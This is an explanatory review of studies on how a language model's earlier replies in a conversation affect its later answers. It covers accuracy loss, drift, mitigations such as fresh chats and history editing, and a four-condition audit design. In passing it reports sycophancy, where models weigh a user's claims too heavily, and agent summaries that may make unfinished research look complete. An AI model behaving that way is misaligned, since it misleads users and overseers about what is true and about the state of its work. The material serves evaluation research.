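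| Number of messages | GPT-4o, good run | GPT-4o, bad run | GPT-4o mini, good run | GPT-4o mini, bad run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 81 | 90 | 58 |
| 2 | 87 | 38 | 68 | 23 |
| 4 | 91 | 26 | 74 | 16 |
| 8 | 90 | 19 | 69 | 13 |

Scores fell most when a task was split across two messages instead of one. Laban and colleagues conclude that splitting it further makes little difference. This fits GPT-4o mini better than GPT-4o, whose score in bad runs halved again between two messages and eight.

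One proposed cause is that models rely on their own earlier attempts. Before hearing about the repairs, a model might assume there were none, calculate a profit, and later adjust that figure instead of starting again, which would repeat the error. But models also paid too little attention to facts from the middle of the conversation, which could lower their scores regardless of what they had written earlier.

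Newer models still have this problem. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward and found a 33% loss in accuracy, down from 39% in the original tests. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) finds a similar loss in question answering, and letting models look up documents doesn't remove it.

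### Replacing the model's replies with "Acknowledged"

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the neutral-reply control to find out how much of this loss comes from the model's own words. In nearly 3,000 finished conversations from the same kind of split task, the researchers kept the user's messages and replaced every model reply before the last with "Acknowledged". The model then wrote a new final answer.

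Removing the models' own replies raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Splitting the instructions had lowered the five models' scores by about 0.19 on average, ranging from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B, so removing the replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

This average combines large effects in both directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to other software, but fell by 0.133 on programming, perhaps because the model's earlier drafts contained useful work. Scores also fell by 0.149 for DeepSeek V3.2. Among tasks graded pass or fail, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

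Some of those answers would have changed in any new attempt, so for 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, Li and colleagues also had the model write its final answer again with the history unchanged. Replacing the history raised the score by 0.358 more than trying again did. This suggests that the model's own earlier words considerably worsened its final answers in these conversations, though the researchers had chosen conversations that had gone badly.

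The shorter history doesn't explain the improvement. In a separate comparison, repeating "Acknowledged" until each reply had as many words as the original raised scores by 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the single word.

Li and colleagues then took 237 conversations with poor results and replaced one reply at a time, letting the model write all the later replies again. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. This figure probably overstates how often a single reply caused the poor result, because each conversation had about six chances to improve by luck. When they repeated the replacements behind 60 of the largest effects twice more, only 43 shifted the result in the same direction all three times.

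How close a reply was to the end made almost no difference to its effect. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, by contrast, the latest turn had the most influence. The tasks may explain the difference. A wrong assumption about the cost of repairs remains relevant until the final calculation, whereas a refusal five turns ago has little bearing on a new request. The effect of agreeing with a statement could last or fade, depending on what comes later. A yes to "Many farms cause animals more pain than they need to" remains relevant however late the meat tax comes up, while a yes to an unrelated question would probably soon stop mattering.

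### Does drift level off?

Even if every turn pushes a model in the same direction, its position needn't keep moving. Suppose each turn adds 0.2 to the log-odds of accepting the meat tax, but only a share *k* of the earlier shift survives to the next turn:

new shift = *k* × old shift + 0.2

If *k* is 1, nothing fades and the shift grows by 0.2 per turn without limit. If *k* is 0.8, the shift approaches 0.2/(1 − 0.8) = 1.0 and stays there, because at that point each turn removes as much as it adds. For a model that accepts the tax 60% of the time in a fresh chat, the chances of a yes are:

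| Turns | Earlier pushes fade (*k* = 0.8) | Nothing fades (*k* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | 73% |
| 8 | 78% | 88% |
| 20 | 80% | 99% |

After three turns, an experimenter could hardly tell the two cases apart, although they lead to very different conversations.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More* that a model's drift levels off. In one experiment, three small or mid-sized open models had to keep rewriting a passage as exactly three formal bullet points, while the user increasingly asked for a chatty tone and personal anecdotes. In another, the models played customers of a shop or an airline. At each turn, the experimenters compared the model's probabilities for the next words with those of GPT-4.1, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence went up and down but didn't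 keep rising.

To estimate the level, they fitted a straight line to the changes between turns:

change in divergence = *a* + *b* × current divergence

The change is zero when the divergence equals −*a*/*b*, and *b* corresponds to *k* − 1 in the example above. Dongre and colleagues interpret a negative *b* as a force that pulls the model back toward its usual level. But numbers drawn at random around a fixed average also give a *b* of about −1, because a lower number usually follows a high one. For Llama-3.1-70B, *b* was −1.05, which fits the claim that divergence didn't build up but isn't evidence of a restoring force.

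One of the fits contradicts the idea of a stable level. When the experimenters reminded Llama-3.1-8B of its original goal, *b* was −2.44, so *k* would be −1.44. According to that equation, a model 1 point above its level would be 1.44 points below it on the next turn and about 2.1 above it on the turn after that, swinging further away each time. Each eight-turn conversation gives only seven changes to fit, so these estimates are very rough.

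The measure is a bigger problem for studying opinions, because it compares the tested model with GPT-4.1, which read the same conversation. If both models moved toward the user together, the divergence between them would stay the same even though their positions had changed.

### Repetition and new material

Other studies give better evidence that some changes level off. In *Firm or Fickle*, GPT-4o's accuracy hardly varied over eight rounds of challenges, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. In Jiang and colleagues' debates, GPT-4o changed its stance less often as the debate went on, with the rate falling by about 1.1 percentage points per turn. This result isn't conclusive, because rarer changes can still add up if they all go the same way, and the later turns come only from the longer debates.

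*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses follow-up questions from real patients and finds both patterns. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on a patient's first question to 59.0 on the third, then stayed near 60. A Llama model's average score fell at every turn, reaching 38.8 on the sixth question. But patients asked a different question at each turn, so some of the decline may have come from harder questions. Also, only 40 conversations reached a sixth question.

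Three results suggest that shifts grow as the context gets longer. Changed choices became more common over ten rounds of persuasion, longer conservative texts had a larger effect, and themes of injury were more common in therapy interviews when the earlier conversation was included than when it wasn't. In each case, later turns or pages added new material that pointed in much the same direction. Repeating the same pressure seems to have less effect. In *Firm or Fickle*, accuracy stayed fairly stable when the user sent the same challenge eight times, but some models' accuracy dropped sharply when the challenges varied.

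This difference may arise because models use the conversation as evidence about what to say next, and a repeated message adds little new evidence. None of these experiments tested that explanation directly.

Answers that stay the same at first can still change later. An experiment that covered only the early, flat part of Bigelow and colleagues' S-shaped curve would have made the model look stable.

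## When an earlier answer should count, and how to limit it

A model that ignored its earlier answers would be hard to talk to, because it would contradict itself, use words in senses other than the ones agreed on, and lose results it had just worked out. So before limiting the influence of earlier answers, we need to know which influence is worth keeping.

### Four ways to depend on an earlier answer

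Sometimes earlier answers oblige a model to accept the next statement. Suppose it agrees that:

1. Any way of farming that causes animals needless suffering is wrong.
2. Governments should tax the meat from any way of farming that is wrong.
3. Keeping pigs in narrow crates is a way of farming that causes them needless suffering.

It follows that governments should tax meat from pigs kept in narrow crates, and a model can't coherently hold all three premises and reject the tax. Being nearly sure of the premises also limits how much it can doubt the conclusion. Adams and Levine define the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false. They state a theorem that the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. If the model gives each premise a probability of 0.95, it must give the tax at least 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.85. If it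 gives each premise only 0.80, the minimum drops to 0.40, so it can lean toward every premise and still coherently lean against the tax. (The theorem concerns degrees of belief, which may differ from how often a model prints "Yes".)

A model can also respond by giving up a premise, which Harman (1984) points out is sometimes better than accepting what follows from one's beliefs. After seeing the conclusion, a model might decide that the second premise was too sweeping, because governments could ban a wrongful practice instead of taxing it. The debate rules in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) allow for this, since conceding a claim adds it to the speaker's commitments and retracting it removes it.

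An answer given after earlier turns can be better than one from a fresh chat. If a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to each premise in separate chats but only 0.60 to the tax they entail, its answers are incoherent, and a rise to 0.85 after the premises would be an improvement. The series about animals is different because its first three statements don't entail the meat tax, so someone could accept all three and prefer stricter inspections.

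An answer should also depend on the conversation when the user and the model have agreed on what a word means. Suppose they agree to call a farm "small" if it has fewer than 50 pigs, and the user later asks whether a farm with 60 pigs would get a small-farm exemption from the tax. The answer should be no, whatever the model would say in a fresh chat. But if the user has since pasted in a law that sets the limit at 100, the model has to work out whether the question is about the law or the user's own proposal, and should ask if it can't tell.

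A model's earlier replies can help or hurt its later answers. In one kind of task in *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), good earlier replies restated easily overlooked conditions as fixed requirements, which helped models keep to them. The benefit disappeared when the experimenters removed those replies. In another kind of task, the user kept revising dates, budgets and room assignments, and the models' own summaries could preserve outdated values.

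New evidence should also change later answers. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates messages that only express disagreement from those that supply relevant information. Many real messages do both. A user who writes "I'm a vet, I've inspected 200 of these farms, and the pigs weren't in pain" gives testimony that deserves some weight, though the model can't check it. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found that models also revise their answers in response to claims from other sources, and do so more when the claims look better supported. They conclude that updating on such claims is generally useful, and that models are sycophantic on factual questions because they give the user's word too much weight. Training a model to resist its users may therefore make it resist good evidence too.

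A model's earlier "Yes" rarely adds new evidence, but a reply that records a calculation or a figure the model looked up can, because that work may appear nowhere else in the conversation.

Mere repetition of an earlier answer can be hard to tell from helpfulness. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code to group data with a method called UMAP, then asked for another method, t-SNE. The model carried over a distance setting that belonged with UMAP, which introduced a bug. It got the new version right when it couldn't see its earlier code. Yet someone who asks for a different method usually wants the file names and most other settings to stay the same, so copying is often correct.

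### Does dependence make long conversations unreliable?

Much of the worry about long conversations rests on an argument like this:

1. Later answers depend on earlier ones.
2. That dependence is not warranted.
3. It is large enough to matter.
4. So long conversations are less reliable than fresh ones.

Huang and colleagues estimate that 36.4% of user turns in their sample of real chats could be answered from the current message alone. To look for effects of earlier replies, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 responses by GPT-5.2 for mistakes, false facts or habits that had spread from those replies, and it flagged 14.3%. For the 96 flagged responses in the three most common categories, they then replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and left the user's messages unchanged. None of the new responses was flagged, which suggests that the earlier replies caused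 the problems, rather than the user's messages, the topic or the length of the conversation.

That is good evidence that length isn't the cause, but it overstates the effect of the earlier replies. With those replies removed, a judge looking for errors carried over from them will find hardly any, and some errors would have disappeared in any second attempt. Li and colleagues controlled for second attempts in 40 conversations, most of which had gone badly. They replaced one earlier reply at a time with "Acknowledged" and compared the outcome with a rerun that kept the reply. Of 219 replacements, 57 improved the result, 35 made it worse and 127 made no difference. So later answers do depend on earlier ones, but most individual replies had no measurable effect.

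Valid arguments, agreed meanings and recorded work all justify some dependence on earlier turns, so the claim that this dependence is unwarranted is too broad. Defenders of the claim can answer that models don't distinguish good reasons from bad. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, had GPT-4o rate how closely each final answer followed the reply before it. The ratings were about the same whether the final answer was right or wrong. But a conversation in which the model dropped a bad idea and then answered correctly counts among the right answers, so the similar ratings don't show that models keep bad ideas as readily as good ones. GPT-4o also attributed more than 70% of the wrong answers to earlier replies, but reading the conversations can't establish what would have happened without those replies.

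A better test is to change who appears to have made a mistake. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, cites an experiment by Tsui on 14 open models without step-by-step reasoning. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from outside. This difference is unjustified, because the source of an error shouldn't affect whether a model corrects it. A model also has no good reason to keep an assumption that the user has withdrawn. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) compares conversations in which users clarify, reject or revise their requests with single messages containing the same information. It finds that models do worse in the conversations, and that the gap can persist or widen as the dialogue continues. This may be partly because the instructions are spread across several messages, but the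 results show that correcting a model doesn't always undo the effect of earlier turns.

The effect may be real but too small to worry about in current models. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8's score fell 6.1 points, from 74.7% on opening requests to 68.6% on second follow-ups, and GPT-5.4-mini's fell only 2.1. These losses may be partly artificial, because the judge didn't see earlier tool results and could have thought that information properly reused from them was made up. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* found at least one model that kept nearly all of its single-message performance.

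But a small rate per turn can affect many conversations. In Huang and colleagues' sample, only a seventh of the responses were flagged, but 59 of the 150 conversations contained at least one of them. Some losses are also large. In *ThReadMed-QA*, Claude Haiku scored 72.3 on patients' first questions and 25.0 points lower by the third. Whether an effect matters also depends on the use. A ten-point shift in how often a model accepts the meat tax would ruin an opinion survey but might not matter to someone drafting a letter.

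Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would also require that the dependence does more harm than good, which varies by task, and that the harm grows with the length of the conversation. But Opus 4.8 lost the most at the first follow-up and then recovered 3.2 points at the second. A narrower conclusion holds up better, which is that when earlier turns have no proper bearing on a question, an answer given after them is weaker evidence of what the model would say if asked that question alone.

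### Starting again, and asking differently

A fresh chat removes every influence of the earlier conversation, wanted or not. When Huang and colleagues deleted everything before the current message, response quality fell substantially. A fresh chat works best when the user can carry over what matters, such as when a model reviews finished work.

Song tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts, each with five planted errors. The score combined the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a fresh chat scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the chat that already contained the first. The fresh review was not clearly better than a single review in the original chat, which scored 27.1%. Song had first reported a significant advantage over the single review too, but withdrew that claim after excluding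 a run whose records could not be verified. The fresh review requires an extra session and still found only 27% of the errors, but a new chat is a better place for a second check than the old one.

Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new chat. This is risky because the model's earlier mistakes are still in the conversation when it writes the summary. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tested a separate model that extracted the task from a conversation and passed its analysis on. Accuracy on maths problems was 60% without this step, 80% when the separate model was given only the user's messages, and 40% when it was also given the assistant's replies. These figures come from single trials on hard problems, but results on programming and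 database tasks were also much better when the replies were hidden. Users would do better to copy their own messages into the new chat.

Mixing the order of questions is more useful to researchers than to users. Earlier turns can influence answers within each conversation as much as before, but the average across conversations no longer depends on a single order. Temkit's test of interleaving good and bad items found little evidence that mixing makes each answer more accurate.

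Asking both a statement and its negation catches a general lean toward "yes" or "no". Suppose a model accepts "Governments should tax meat" 70% of the time and "Governments should not tax meat" 50% of the time, though the two contradict each other. If a no to the negation counts as support, the two wordings give 70% and 50% support, or 60% on average. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly toward yes and others strongly toward no, so no single correction would work for all of them. The method doubles the number of questions, and their wording can also influence the answers, so *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* avoids phrases such as "wouldn't you agree".

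### Editing the history

Developers can remove a model's earlier replies from its input without ending the conversation. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), masking these replies at every turn raised final accuracy on questions about videos by 6 to 12 percentage points. The benefit is less clear in ordinary chats. Huang and colleagues found a modest loss of quality when they replaced the replies with a placeholder. They then trained a classifier to decide at each turn whether the model needed its earlier replies. This approach kept over 99% of the performance of the full history, but still used 87% of the tokens.

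Whether removal helps depends mainly on where the necessary information is. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* compared three kinds of task, and the results here are for GPT-5.4. For the last column, a separate model restated the task from the user's messages, then replaced the old conversation with this restatement and a note of any earlier work it judged correct.

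| Task | Full history | Replies removed | Task rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions split over several messages | 60.4% | 74.5% | 77.2% |
| Working with a user on maths and code | 55.0% | 60.0% | 62.5% |
| Customer service using software tools | 68.4% | 0.0% | 57.9% |

The split instructions came from a set chosen for difficulty, which may exaggerate the gains. But on a full set of database tasks, rebuilding still raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 56.1% to 75.7%. The gaps in the middle row are at most three problems out of 40. The last row has a zero because the results of each diagnostic check appeared only in the assistant's turns, so without them the model repeated its checks until it ran out of steps. Rebuilding the task avoided this failure but never did better than the full history on customer service.

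Restating the task without deleting anything is safer but less effective. When Laban and colleagues repeated all the user's earlier messages at the end of a conversation, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 93.0 when it got the whole task in one message. That method requires knowing which turn is last. A real system could instead repeat the earlier messages at every turn, but this raised the score only to 65.3. Reminders can also help a model keep an assigned character. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that in long coding sessions, an inserted reminder worked much better than unrelated text of the same form, and that its advantage did not fade over roughly the next hundred messages.

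Summarizing earlier turns has had mixed results. In the real chats that Huang and colleagues studied, replacing each reply with one sentence often worked as well as keeping it in full, and made the new responses about 25% shorter. But in the database tasks above, a model told to compress the conversation faithfully scored between 47.7% and 53.3%, no better than with the full history. It flagged no errors in 340 summaries when its instructions didn't ask it to look for them. A faithful summary of a mistaken reply keeps the mistake, though a one-sentence summary probably leaves less room for it, and many of the real chats didn't need the earlier reply.

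Summaries can also get credit for what they delete. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, studied models acting step by step in mazes, online shops and six other settings. While writing a new reply, the models directed unusually strong attention to the same positions in their previous replies, as if following a template. Wan and colleagues call this conversational inertia. They compared keeping the full history, keeping the last six rounds, and clearing all but the latest round whenever the history reached twelve, with or without a summary of what was cleared. These are the average scores:

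| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Periodic clearing | Clearing with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

On average, clearing with a summary worked no better than clearing alone. When the model kept no recent rounds in a web research task, it answered before its step limit in 63.7% of cases with a summary and 29.3% without one. These early answers scored an average of 37.4 with the summary and 56.0 without it, so a summary may make unfinished research look complete. The overall score was still not lower with the summary, at 27.7 compared with 25.0 without it.

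Training can reduce the problem without editing each conversation. Chen and colleagues reward a model for ending a conversation with the kind of answer it would give if all the user's information came in one message. This aims to reduce only the influence of the model's own replies, while keeping the user's evidence. Removing the internal direction that Armstrong found also requires access to the model's internals, and doing so damaged some models.

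### Auditing one answer

A researcher who wants to know whether earlier agreements affect the answer on the meat tax first has to rewrite the statement. "Such farms" means nothing in a fresh chat, so the target could be "Governments should tax meat to reduce the number of animals on factory farms." The audit then puts it to the model in four conditions:

- The statement comes alone in a fresh chat.
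- It follows three related statements, with "Yes" written in as the model's reply to each.
- It follows the same three statements, with "No" written in each time.
- It follows three unrelated statements of similar length, such as "Libraries should open on Sundays", each with a "Yes".

The related statements should be ones the model sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects, so that both forced answers are plausible. Their order should vary between runs. Half the runs in each condition should use the opposite target statement, that governments should not tax meat for this purpose, and count "no" as support for the tax.

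The number of runs depends on the smallest shift worth detecting. Suppose the model supports the tax 50% of the time when asked alone, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. This chance is called the power of the test. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no real difference, the number needed in each condition is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

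The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much yes/no answers vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the shift. Four conditions therefore need 1,540 runs. Detecting a rise to 55% would take about 1,562 runs per condition, because halving the shift roughly quadruples the number needed. Keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% across three comparisons takes about 513 runs per condition for the ten-point shift.

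These invented results show how to read the audit:

| Alone | After related yeses | After related noes | After unrelated yeses | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% | Agreeing with these statements matters |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 50% | The statements matter, however the model answers |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% | Any earlier conversation has this effect |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 60% | Earlier yeses and noes matter, whatever the topic |

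The second column minus the first measures the foot-in-the-door pattern, and the second minus the third measures the effect of the model's own answers. The opposite target matters most for the last row. If the model were just repeating its last word, it would say yes more often to both targets, and support for the tax, averaged across the two, would stay at 50%.

If the software shows the model's probabilities, a single run gives the chance of a yes for that exact transcript, and the researcher can use the other runs to test new wordings and statements. Sampling one transcript 385 times gives a precise estimate for that transcript but little evidence about any other.

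None of these results alone would show that the influence was unwarranted. To test that, the researcher can repeat the audit with the three premises about pig crates and the tax that follows from them. If support for the tax was low in a fresh chat, strong agreement with the premises should raise it, and in this case the problem would be a model whose support didn't rise.
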